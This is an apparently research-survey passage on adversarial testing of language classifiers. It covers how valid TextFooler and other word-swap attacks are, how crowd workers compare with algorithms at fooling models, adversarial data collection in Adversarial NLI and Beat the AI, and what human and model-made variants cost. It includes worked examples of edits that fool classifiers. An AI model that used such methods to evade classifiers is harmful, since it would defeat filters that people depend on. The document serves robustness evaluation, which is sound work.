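Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, found that the texts it altered mostly kept their original labels. They had two native speakers label a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, including 100 altered texts for each of two tasks. Their figures seem too favorable compared with those from later checks.

| Study | Texts | What counts as success | Result |
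|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Short film reviews | Same label as the original text | 92% |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI pairs | Same label as the original text | 85% |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Film and business reviews | The expected label | 85.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | Film and business reviews | Meaning preserved (average of at least 4 out of 5) | 3.28 |
| *Adversarial GLUE* | Short film reviews that fooled three models | Four of five votes for the original label | 37% |
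| *Adversarial GLUE* | MNLI pairs that fooled three models | Four of five votes for the original label | 22% |

Part of the difference comes from the task. A film review usually expresses its opinion in several words, so one bad synonym seldom reverses it. But an inference label can depend on a single noun, so changing "kid" to "girl" can make the label wrong.

Scoring a model depends only on whether the label is still correct, so a low rating for preserving meaning does not by itself make the label wrong. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" changes the meaning of a review, but the review may still be positive. Conversely, Morris and colleagues imagine a task in which a model must say whether a passage is in modern or Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the correct answer.

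The strict vote alone cannot explain the low figures in the last two rows, because it rejects many texts only where readers often disagree. If every reader had an 86% chance of giving the expected label to every text, 85% of the texts would still get at least four votes out of five.

The remaining explanation is that the transfer filter in *Adversarial GLUE* kept invalid variants more often than valid ones. Suppose that 1,000 TextFooler variants fool one model and 200 of them are invalid. If 80% of the invalid ones and 25% of the valid ones also fool the other two models, 360 remain, and 160 of those, or 44%, are invalid. The 36% that remain in this example match the share of TextFooler's film reviews that passed the filter. The 80% and 25% are guesses, but the example shows that such a filter can make a reasonable attack look very poor. A vote on a random sample of the discarded variants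 would have shown whether this happened.

### Whether a model can do the checking

Human votes are slow, and many recent tests leave the decision to language models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) describes a fully automatic version, in which a model generated 5,673 variants of the 100 arithmetic questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Six of the seven groups of variants keep the original answer, for example by paraphrasing the question or adding irrelevant sentences. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the right response is to say so.

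Each variant had to pass several checks. One tested whether the quantities needed for the answer were still there. In four of the groups, a language model also checked that everything in the original still follows from the new text. In most groups, a second model check tested whether the meaning was intact or the added material was irrelevant. In total, 4,473 variants (78.9%) passed, but no person reviewed a sample, so it is not known how many of them are faulty or how many of the 1,200 rejected variants were sound. Golsefid acknowledges that the model judges may be biased and recommends comparing them with human annotators.

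The entailment gate can pass a variant whose answer has changed. Suppose Tom buys 12 apples and eats three, and the question is how many are left. If the generator adds that Tom gave two to his sister, everything in the original still follows from the new text, but the answer changes from nine to seven. For variants that add material, the decision therefore depends on the second check alone.

In the unanswerable group, where questions have an impossible premise, three commercial models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, responded acceptably only 7% to 8% of the time. The small open model phi4-mini managed 47%, although it was by far the weakest on the unaltered questions. It may just be more likely to object to a question. But the same pattern would appear if the judge had accepted some questions as unanswerable that do have an answer, because stronger models would answer them and be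 marked wrong. GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, scored the responses in this group.

Earlier evidence is mixed as well. The filters that Chataigner and colleagues used on paraphrases worked well for changed prepositions but did not improve the synonyms. Romanou and colleagues report 94% agreement between GPT-5 and their experts, but raw agreement is not very informative when nearly all the items are valid. The useful measure is the share of human-rejected variants that the judge also rejects.

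Human checkers do not set a high standard either. A current frontier model would very likely beat the qualified MNLI workers on ordinary items, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose a test has 1,000 valid variants and the tested model fails 100 of them. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% at random leaves the failure rate at 10%. Suppose instead that the judge makes the same mistake as the tested model on 50 of the 100 failed variants and rejects them, along with 5% of the 900 that the model gets right. Then 50 failures remain among 905 variants, and the measured failure rate is 5.5%, little more than half the true rate.

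Wrong answer keys also go undetected when the judge model and the tested model make the same mistake. If an edit changes the correct answer but both models still treat the old one as correct, the judge accepts the variant and the scorer marks the tested model's wrong answer as right.

Choosing a judge from another developer should reduce the overlap, though models trained on similar text may still make the same mistakes. A human check of a random sample is more reliable. If people read 200 admitted variants and find no wrong key, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the rest have one, which is roughly the share that lowered the score by one point in the first example.

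### Whether it matters that people can see the change

Research on attacks began with images, where a program can alter pixels so slightly that nobody sees a difference. A changed word is always visible next to the original, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault. Yangyi Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that it is not always a fault, since someone who disguises an insult to get it past a filter only needs readers to understand it. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), reply that some attacks, such as fake reviews and phishing emails, fail if the reader finds them odd.

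In one study, crowd workers rated film reviews, some of them altered using four attacks, from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Workers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts as suspicion, the shares are 71% and 61%. The paper describes this second threshold as closer to the 60.33% reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. That is true for altered texts, but participants in that earlier study suspected only 21.43% of originals. With either threshold, the gap between altered and original reviews is ten percentage points, compared with 39 in the earlier study.

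Workers' judgements of how suspicious a review looks seem rather unstable. When three workers rated the same review, their scores differed from the median by 0.61 on average. Three scores drawn at random from all the scores would differ from their median by about 0.70, so the workers agreed only a little more than they would by chance. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the reviews had been altered. The average score for unaltered reviews rose from 2.05 to 2.42, the same average that altered reviews had received without the warning.

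In a second study, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, asked workers a different question. They showed both versions of each text, highlighted the words that TextFooler had changed, and asked how close the two were. Workers rated only 17% of film reviews and 10% of customer reviews "very close". Changed names stood out most, as in a review where cables imported "from the us and china" became cables imported from "the us and porcelain". But the three kinds of odd change examined in the customer reviews (names, word endings and foreign words) explained less than 1% of the variation in the ratings.

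A robustness test can use changes that readers notice. Typing errors are easy to see, yet they did better than any other word-level attack in the *Adversarial GLUE* vote. Whether a change looks suspicious matters when the test is meant to represent an attacker who has to deceive a reader.

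## Whether people find failures that algorithms miss

An attack algorithm can try thousands of edits to a text, but only of the kinds its designer allowed. A person tries far fewer but can draw on everything they know about the language. Whether people find failures that algorithms miss depends largely on how freely they can use that knowledge.

### The same reviews for people and algorithms

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) provides the most direct comparison. Its 43 crowd workers replaced single words in 170 film reviews to fool a sentiment classifier while preserving the meaning and grammar. The classifier, a version of RoBERTa, labelled 93.8% of the unaltered reviews correctly. Workers made at least 15 rounds of changes to each review and saw the classifier's new prediction after each round. They also saw every word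 coloured by its saliency, which is how much the classifier's confidence changes when that word is missing.

The researchers ran four attack algorithms on the same reviews: TextFooler, BAE, a genetic search (Genetic) and SememePSO. SememePSO searches among words that share basic units of meaning, moving a swarm of candidate edits towards the best ones found so far. Other crowd workers then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results.

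| | Fooled the classifier | Of these, kept the sentiment | Both | Fall in naturalness | Added grammar errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 34.7% | 10.9 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 37.1% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 92.4% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 56.5% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 22.4% | 140,956 |

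"Both" is the product of the first two columns. It is approximate, because the researchers set aside texts whose average rating fell exactly between negative and positive. The naturalness scale has five points, and a negative fall means raters found the altered texts more natural than the originals. The grammar column gives the share of reviews in which a grammar checker found more errors after the edits. The naturalness and query figures cover only edits that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment.

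People fooled the classifier more often than Genetic and BAE did, but they produced the fewest valid failures because so many of their edits changed the sentiment. They produced a valid failure for about 28% of the reviews, compared with 92% for TextFooler. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports a lower validity of 85.9% for TextFooler. Even at that rate, it would produce valid failures for about 85% of the reviews, so its lead does not depend on lenient raters.

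The algorithms also left few failures for people to find. SememePSO fooled the classifier on all 170 reviews, so it missed a failure only where its edit had changed the review's sentiment. TextFooler probably fooled the classifier on most of those reviews without changing the sentiment.

The scoring may have put people at a disadvantage because raters saw only the first version of each review that fooled the classifier, even though workers had to continue to at least the fifteenth round. A worker who first fooled the classifier with a crude substitution and then found a better one got no credit for the improvement.

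The people's successful edits did not read more naturally than the algorithms' either. None of the differences was statistically significant, but fewer than 50 human edits were left at this stage, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In grammar, people did about as well as Genetic, better than TextFooler and BAE, and worse than SememePSO.

In one example, a reviewer called a film one of the "dullest" ever. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", SememePSO to "deepest" and a crowd worker to "simplest". All three changes fooled the classifier, though raters still judged the reviews clearly negative. On its own, "one of the neatest movies" is praise, so the algorithms might preserve sentiment less often in single sentences than in full reviews.

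### How people chose their words

People averaged 10.9 queries, compared with hundreds or thousands for the algorithms, but their count leaves out the queries used to colour the words by saliency. Measuring saliency takes about one query per word, so colouring a 200-word review once takes about 200. TextFooler's total includes the queries for a similar pass over the text. Adding 200 queries would raise the people's average to about 211, much closer to BAE's 293 but still below it.

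The colours may not have helped much, though. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, reanalysed the edits that had preserved a review's sentiment and found almost no link between a word's saliency and how early a worker replaced it (a correlation of −0.05). Reviews in which workers had replaced more salient words fooled the classifier more often, but the correlation was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success. Most of the effect on the classifier's confidence came in the first six rounds.

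People and algorithms differed more in their choice of replacement words. Algorithms tend to replace a common word with a rare one, such as "annoying" with "galling". In Mozes and colleagues' data, the algorithms' new words were typically 4 to 12 times rarer in the classifier's training text than the words they replaced, while people's were less than twice as rare. When a classifier fails on an algorithm's variant, the new word may have been too rare in the training text. The variants people wrote that fooled the classifier show that it also fails on familiar words, which is more worrying because ordinary users write them all the time.

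People chose replacements closer in meaning to the original words than every algorithm except Genetic did. However, the human edits that fooled the classifier were further in meaning from the original words than those that did not, so even people who knew the language well had to lose some of the original meaning to change the prediction.

The paper also concludes that people target sentiment words more than algorithms do, but the difference is small. Sentiment words made up 22.9% of the words that people replaced, compared with 21.8% for SememePSO and 16.5% to 19.8% for the other algorithms.

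All these results come from one task, one dataset and a classifier design from 2019. The rules also prevented workers from rephrasing clauses or adding remarks, which are the kinds of changes people make best. In a practice task, the same workers wrote whole reviews to fool the classifier and succeeded 80% of the time. When they replaced single words without having to preserve meaning or grammar, they succeeded 86% of the time. When they had to preserve both, they succeeded only 49% of the time, so requiring validity seems to have lowered their success more than limiting them to single words did. However, the practice figures count any change of prediction as a success, and some of those texts may not have had the intended sentiment.

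### Writing freely against a model

Two earlier projects let people write whatever they liked while a model responded. Both asked for new items instead of edits to a seed item, so they are better evidence of what people can find than of how to make variants.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected inference pairs in three rounds:

1. A crowd worker gets a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
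2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it gives each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, the worker suggests why, and two other people check the label. A third person decides if the two disagree.
5. After each round, the researchers train a stronger model on the new pairs and begin again with new passages.

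| Round | Target | Model disagreed with the writer | Disagreed, and checkers confirmed the label | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several stronger RoBERTa models | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

Only about half of the apparent failures were confirmed by the check, which is close to the 58% for replaced words. Writers trying to fool a model often produce items whose intended label is wrong or doubtful, whether or not they are free to rephrase.

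The confirmed failures include many that no word-swapping program would produce. One passage describes a newspaper editor's assassination, and the model did not recognise that the hypothesis "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia" follows from it. In another passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, and a reader must know why people chant names to see that this follows.

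Writers also changed their methods as the models improved, which an algorithm with a fixed list of allowed edits cannot do. An expert sorted 500 pairs from each round by the reasoning they required. The share involving numbers fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third (17% in the paper's text), while the share that relied on outside facts rose from 53% to 63%. Some of this shift may come from the third round's more varied passages, which included news, fiction and instructions.

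Nie and colleagues did not run an algorithm on the same passages, so their results don't prove that one would have missed these failures. In 2019, hardly any programs could write hypotheses as freely as people could. Today, the comparison would use a language model instructed to write misleading hypotheses.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for reading comprehension. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped enough with the worker's (an F1 score above 40%), it counted as correct, and the worker tried again until the model failed. The study used three models in turn, which allows a rare comparison of how well people find failures in weak and strong models.

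| Target | F1 on ordinary questions | Attempts that beat it | Questions that other people could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.6% |

In these 2020 results, RoBERTa made few mistakes on the ordinary test, yet crowd workers beat it on nearly half of their attempts. The last column uses a lenient standard, because a question counted as answerable if at least one of three other people gave the expected answer. People also found the questions written against RoBERTa harder than those written against BiDAF. On the final test questions, a randomly chosen person scored 73.7 F1 on the RoBERTa set and 78.5 on the BiDAF set.

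Questions written to fool the models shared shorter runs of words with the passage than ordinary questions did, and they relied more on paraphrase, comparison and background knowledge. The reduced overlap was partly due to the question-writing page, which advised workers to avoid words from the passage.

### Why the target model scores worst

Keeping only the items that a model fails distorts any later comparison that includes that model. Suppose models A and B take a test of 1,000 items and each fails 100, so both score 90%, and B's mistakes are unrelated to A's. If a tester then makes a new test from the 100 items that A failed, A scores 0%, while B fails about 10 of them and scores about 90%. A test made from B's failures would reverse the result.

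A worse model can even score higher than A on the new test. If model C failed a random 200 of the original items, twice as many as A, it would score about 80% on the test made from A's failures.

Real models share many of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Bartolo and colleagues measured part of this effect by retraining each target model on the same data with different random seeds. The original models had given no exactly correct answers to the questions collected against them. The retrained models answered 10.7% correctly for BiDAF, 19.7% for BERT and 15.7% for RoBERTa. They were no better than the originals, so they gained up to 20 points only because their mistakes were slightly different.

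Their results also include a case much like that of A and B. When BERT and RoBERTa had both trained on SQuAD, their average F1 scores were:

| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| Written to beat BERT | 35.9 | 43.5 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 28.9 | 26.7 |

The two models were almost equal on ordinary questions, and each did worse than the other on the questions written against it. BERT scored 28.9 on the questions written to beat RoBERTa, but would have scored about 87 if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated. The workers had therefore found questions that were hard for both models, and selecting questions against a particular model explains only a small part of the low scores. This selection matters much more when deciding which model is better.

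The inference data show the same pattern. Before training on the round being tested, RoBERTa scored 19.3% on the second round and 20.4% on the third, both of which people had written to fool it. BERT, with similar training data, scored 32.6% and 33.4%, although it was the weaker model on standard tests. Guessing would score 33%, so BERT led only because it performed at about chance while RoBERTa performed well below it. After both models had trained on all three rounds, RoBERTa was slightly ahead again, scoring 44.4% on the third round to BERT's 43.5%.

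### Objections to a model in the loop, and replies

Gardner and colleagues don't use models to build contrast sets, because that could bias the sets towards one model's quirks. They have a similar worry about contrast sets that people write long after a dataset's release, since the writers may already know how existing models fail.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. This method rewards developers for making a model that differs from the models used to select the items, even if it is no better. For instance, a developer could train a new model on entirely different text so that it makes different mistakes.

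They also warn that such a test can leave out whole skills. If the target handles negation well, few items about negation will remain, so a later model that is bad at negation will lose almost no points for it.

Looking for failures is still useful because ordinary tests become inefficient as models improve. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand test items are enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the errors, takes about a hundred times as many. However, they prefer larger and harder tests that do not depend on any model's mistakes.

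Using several targets reduces the bias, but it makes comparisons fair only among those targets. If the tester in the example keeps every item that either A or B failed, the new test has about 190 items. A and B each get about 90 of them right, or about 47%, so neither has an advantage. But another model that failed a random 10% of the original items would still score about 90%.

The target models also have to differ enough from one another. In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the weaknesses of a single model. The models had the same design and similar training, and they still scored well below chance on the pairs collected against them. Nie and colleagues say that using more varied groups of models would be simple.

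Repeated rounds address the incentive that worries Bowman and Dahl. A model that does well only because it makes different mistakes can become the next target, and people will then look for its failures. But each round is then a different test, so scores from different rounds cannot be compared.

Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer way to use human attackers, a competition that measures how hard it is to find valid failures of each model. The *Beat the AI* figures allow a rough version of this measure. Multiplying the share of attempts that beat each model by the share of questions that are answerable gives a valid failure rate of about 52% for BiDAF, 40% for BERT and 36% for RoBERTa. Every model faces questions written to exploit its own weaknesses, so none benefits from being unlike the model the writers attacked. A fair ranking would still require the writers to have equal skill, practice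 and pay.

### Label-changing edits by people and by language models

Language models can rephrase text as freely as people can, so they are more comparable to human editors than word-swapping algorithms are. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) compared label-changing edits to the same 488 film reviews from several sources. The human edits came from Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets and Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers. The language model, Llama-2 (2023), received a simple prompt and one worked example. MICE, one of the other programs tested, masks the words that most influence a classifier and fills the gaps until the classifier changes its label.

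| | Experts | Crowd workers | Llama-2 | MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed a classifier's label | 81% | 85% | 70% | 100% |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) changed | 29.3 | 25.0 | 73.9 | 38.5 |
| Text quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.96 | 2.93 | 3.14 | 2.77 |

People made much smaller edits than Llama-2 did. One crowd worker turned a review from negative to positive by changing "terrible" to "incredible", "trash" to "gold" and a few words at the end. Llama-2 changed two and a half to three times as much text as people did. The gap was narrower on inference pairs, where Llama-2 changed 6.15 tokens and crowd workers changed 4.06.

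The first row of the table is a poor measure of correctness because it relies on labels from a BERT classifier that is right only 89% of the time. MICE scores 100% because it uses this classifier while editing. People had already checked the crowd workers' edits, so classifier errors probably account for much of their 15% shortfall. Llama-2's lower score does suggest that it failed to reverse reviews more often than crowd workers did. Its edits to inference pairs changed the classifier's label only 39% of the time, compared with 75% for crowd workers.

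Llama-2's slightly higher text quality is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5 gave the ratings and may have preferred text from another language model.

Relative to the amount of text they changed, people's edits varied more than Llama-2's. Two Llama-2 edits to the same review differed by 61.6 tokens on average, while an expert's edit and a crowd worker's edit differed by 38.7. But edits that change more text can differ more. For example, two edits that change 29.3 and 25.0 tokens can differ from each other by at most 54.3. The human pairs reached 71% of their maximum and Llama-2's pairs 42%. This fits Kaushik and colleagues' finding that two workers seldom edit the same places. The human pairs had an advantage, however, because they came from two groups with different instructions, while one model produced both of Llama-2's edits.

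Llama-2 is now an old model, and current ones would very likely make smaller edits when told to. It is harder to tell whether their edits would be correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation*, found that a model's skill at a task limits its ability to write label-changing edits for it, much as Gardner and colleagues had argued. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human and machine edits as training data for detecting harmful language and concluded that the human edits were better. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used language models to write contrast sets but kept to edits that preserve the label, because without human annotators it would have been hard to tell whether other edits had really changed it.

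Later projects have relied more on the models. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 label-changing edits to inference pairs. They reviewed 10% by hand and judged the quality consistently high. They had no human-written edits of the same pairs for comparison, so their review supports using the model but does not show that it edits better than a person.

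Even people may be unable to tell whether an edit to a specialist text is correct. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a language model to introduce flaws into scientific papers. The model first altered a summary of each paper's reasoning, and annotators accepted 88% of these changes as correct. They found the edits to the papers harder to judge, and disagreed on 40% of those that altered a conclusion. Some edits only inserted the word "significant", which a reader may or may not take as a statistical claim.

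Checks on small samples also have wide margins of error. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) asked people to label 45 model-written edits from each of three datasets. If 36 of 45 edits were correct, the true share could be between about two-thirds and nine-tenths.

Some studies do not consult people. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to reverse that label, and then labels the edited text. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can predict its own behaviour, but it does not show whether the labels are correct, because the model can repeat its own mistakes.

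## What a usable variant costs

A tester pays for every variant that someone writes or generates, including those that fail the validity checks. The cost of one usable variant is therefore

cost = (w + k × q) / s

where w is the cost of writing or generating a candidate, k is the number of checks, q is the cost of each check, and s is the share of candidates the tester keeps.

Usable variants can cost more when a program generates them for free than when a person is paid to write them, because candidates must be checked and some are rejected. Suppose five people check each generated candidate at $0.05 per check, and 40% survive. Each usable variant costs ($0 + 5 × $0.05) / 0.40, or about $0.63. If a careful writer instead charges $0.50 per edit, one person checks it at the same rate, and 95% survive, the cost is ($0.50 + $0.05) / 0.95, or about $0.58.

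The formula omits fixed costs, such as writing a program or training annotators. It also omits the researchers' own time, such as the four weeks Kaushik and colleagues spent reading revisions.

### What crowd workers charge

Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.15 per verification on top of the $0.65 per revision, and three workers checked each revision. If the $0.15 covered all three checks, a usable inference pair cost ($0.65 + $0.15) / 0.91, or $0.88, after discards, and the whole project, including the film reviews, would have cost about $11,200. If each checker received $0.15, a usable pair cost $1.21 and the total would be about $14,000, which is much further from the reported $10,778.14.

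Simpler edits cost less. *CEBaB* (2022) paid $0.25 per edit to change or hide a reviewer's opinion of one aspect of a restaurant, and $0.35 for each batch of ten checks. Even with five checks, an edit would cost only $0.43, before accounting for discarded edits. *Triospect* (2026) required people to rewrite more than half of each text without changing its meaning, and 250 texts cost about $2,000, or $8 each.

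Correcting a machine-written example can be cheaper than writing one from scratch. *WANLI* (2022) paid workers $0.12 per pair to label machine-written inference pairs and revise some of them. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, which implies about 19 seconds per pair. Many revisions only simplified the pair, often reintroducing patterns that models can exploit, so the researchers kept a revision only when both annotators had revised the pair.

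*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* paid each writer $12.40 for work expected to take under an hour. The last task alone, replacing words in four film reviews, took 111 minutes on average, or nearly 28 minutes per review. The standard deviation was 120 minutes, so a few people who left the page open may have raised the average. If the average is right, paying $15 an hour would cost about $7 per review, more than twice the $3.10 the writers received.

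The cost also depends on which edits the tester wants to keep. Raters found that 58% of the edits that fooled the classifier preserved the sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't. About 74% of all the edits were usable and cost roughly $4.20 each, not counting the cost of checking. A tester who wanted only edits that fooled the classifier and preserved the sentiment would keep 28% of all the edits and pay about $11 for each.

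Checking was far cheaper. Raters received £1.50 for 30 ratings, or £0.05 each, and an average of 3.55 people rated each text, so checking one text cost about £0.18. More detailed questions cost more. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* paid Prolific participants £3 for a questionnaire covering nine altered texts, or £0.33 per text. They earned an average of £9.89 an hour, so the questionnaire took about 18 minutes.

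### What specialists charge

Gardner and colleagues put the time for a sentence with a hand-annotated grammatical structure at 15 minutes, compared with one to three minutes for most expert edits. The table shows what three and 15 minutes of work would cost at 2026 hourly rates.

| Who does the work | Hourly rate | Three minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science undergraduates | $5 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
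| People with graduate degrees in science or health | $14 | $0.70 | $3.50 |
| Doctoral students | $15 to $30 | $0.75 to $1.50 | $3.75 to $7.50 |
| Mathematics and science specialists | $90 | $4.50 | $22.50 |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | up to $6.00 | up to $30.00 |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | $8.50 | $42.50 |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | up to $20.00 | up to $100.00 |

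The lower rates come from academic projects. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, paid undergraduates $5 an hour and doctoral students $15. *M2-Verify* (2026) hired 92 people with relevant degrees through Prolific at an average of $14. *DeepFact* (2026) paid PhD students about $30 an hour for more than 400 hours of checking research reports, roughly $12,000 in total.

The higher rates come from advertisements for people to train AI models. *The AI Training Rate Card* from AITraining.jobs gives a median of $90 an hour for mathematics and science roles open to US residents in the four weeks to December 4, 2026. The rates for engineers, physicists and attorneys come from a Bloomberg report summarised in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026). Testers may not have to pay this much, because the median advertised rate in law, medicine and finance ranged from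 $24 on one platform to $300 on another.

Cost also depends on where the workers are. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical test in Bangla, paid physicians in Bangladesh 20 taka for writing a reference answer and 5 taka for checking one. A check took about a minute and cost roughly four US cents, so a qualified doctor can cost as little as a crowd worker elsewhere.

Specialist work often takes longer than three minutes. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers seven African languages, annotators needed four to six minutes to correct a translated prompt and seven to ten if they also had to adapt it to the local culture. The *SafeTutors* annotators took about 2.5 minutes to check a single exchange and six to check a longer conversation.

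### What a model charges

Providers of commercial models charge by the token. The next table applies the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* to an assumed 400 input tokens and 200 output tokens per variant. The last column adds 2,000 output tokens per variant for reasoning.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input, output) | 1,000 variants | 1,000 variants with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
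| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10, $0.50 | $0.14 | $1.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2, $10 | $2.80 | $22.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, $50 | $14.00 | $114.00 |

The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the newer GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol. In the example with five human checks, using GPT-6.1 Sol without reasoning would add less than a cent to the $0.63. The most expensive option in the table costs about $0.11 per variant, which is less than three human checks at $0.05 each.

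Models can also do the checking at similar prices, but extra checks add little information if the models make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges from seven families were worth about two independent ones. Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same answer by one model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

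It takes less human work to have models screen every variant and people check only a sample. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a French robustness test, consists of 4,200 triplets, each with a seed, a lightly edited variant and a heavily edited one. Two models screened every triplet. Three people then reviewed some triplets chosen on the basis of the models' assessments, plus a random 210 of the rest, or 5% of the total. The random sample required 630 readings, while having three people read every triplet would have required 12,600. The researchers replaced four triplets. Sampling works well when nearly all the variants are valid, because the sample only has to confirm that. If a fifth are invalid, checking a sample reveals the problem but leaves most of the bad variants in the test.

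### Editing a question instead of writing a new one

Editing an existing question can be cheaper than writing one. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested whether this saving produces better training data. They started from BoolQ's yes-or-no questions and built groups of similar questions in two steps:

1. A crowd worker sees a question, its paragraph and its answer, and changes the question so that the answer flips. The worker may add or remove up to four words. A RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ is in the loop, and the worker keeps editing until the model has low confidence in the right answer.
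2. Three other workers answer each edited question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred". The researchers drop questions without a consistent majority and those that most workers say the paragraph does not answer. Annotators then answer each remaining question again on its own, without seeing the other edits, and the researchers drop any on which they disagree.

The result was 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, where a cluster is a seed with its variants. An edited question cost $0.20. Khashabi and colleagues did not know what an original BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed a typical price of $0.60 for writing one. The ratio of the editing price to the writing price, r, is then 1/3.

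Let b be the budget, measured in new questions, c the number of questions in a cluster, and C the number of clusters. Each cluster contains one new question and c − 1 edited ones, so

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

If r = 1/3, a cluster of four questions costs as much as two new questions. A budget for 1,500 new questions ($900 at the assumed price) therefore buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions.

At that budget and price, Khashabi and colleagues estimate that training on clusters made RoBERTa about 10% more effective on Gardner and colleagues' BoolQ contrast set and about 5% more effective on MultiRC, another reading test. When an edit cost 60% as much as a new question, the gains were about 9% and 4.5%. When edits cost as much as new questions, so the budget covered the same number of either, clusters did about as well as independent questions on two of the three test sets. The contrast set and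 the MultiRC sample had only 339 and 260 questions, so chance may explain part of the smaller gains.

The results with the full training sets are less favourable. A model trained only on the edited clusters scored 78.6% on the ordinary BoolQ test, compared with 86.1% for one trained on the original BoolQ. It also scored lower on the contrast set (69.3% against 71.1%), but higher on MultiRC (76.5% against 70.3%). Training on both training sets raised the contrast-set score to 76.4% and lowered the ordinary test score only slightly.

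RoBERTa trained on BoolQ scored 86.1% on the original questions and 68.7% on the edited ones, while people scored about 89% on both. Part of that gap arose because the workers who edited the questions could see RoBERTa's confidence. But the study's argument that editing saves money is about training data, and a test uses its questions differently.

### How many questions a set of variants is worth

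A test uses its questions to estimate how often a model is right, and several variants of one seed are less informative than the same number of unrelated questions. If a model does not know who won a battle, it will probably fail every rewording of the question. Let n be the total number of questions and ρ the correlation between results within a cluster. It is 1 if the model always gets a whole cluster right or a whole cluster wrong, and 0 if its result on one question reveals nothing about the others. The effective number of questions is

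n ÷ (1 + (c − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 questions in clusters of four are equivalent to 3,000 / 2.5 = 1,200 independent questions. The same money would have bought 1,500 independent questions, so the clustered questions give a less precise estimate of accuracy, even though each is cheaper.

Combining this formula with the budget formula gives a simple rule. For estimating accuracy, clusters are the better purchase only if

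ρ + r + (c − 1)ρr < 1

With r = 1/3 and clusters of four, ρ must be below 1/3. Free edits always add some information, but a cluster never gives more information than 1/ρ independent questions. At ρ = 0.5, a seed with a thousand variants gives less information than two unrelated questions.

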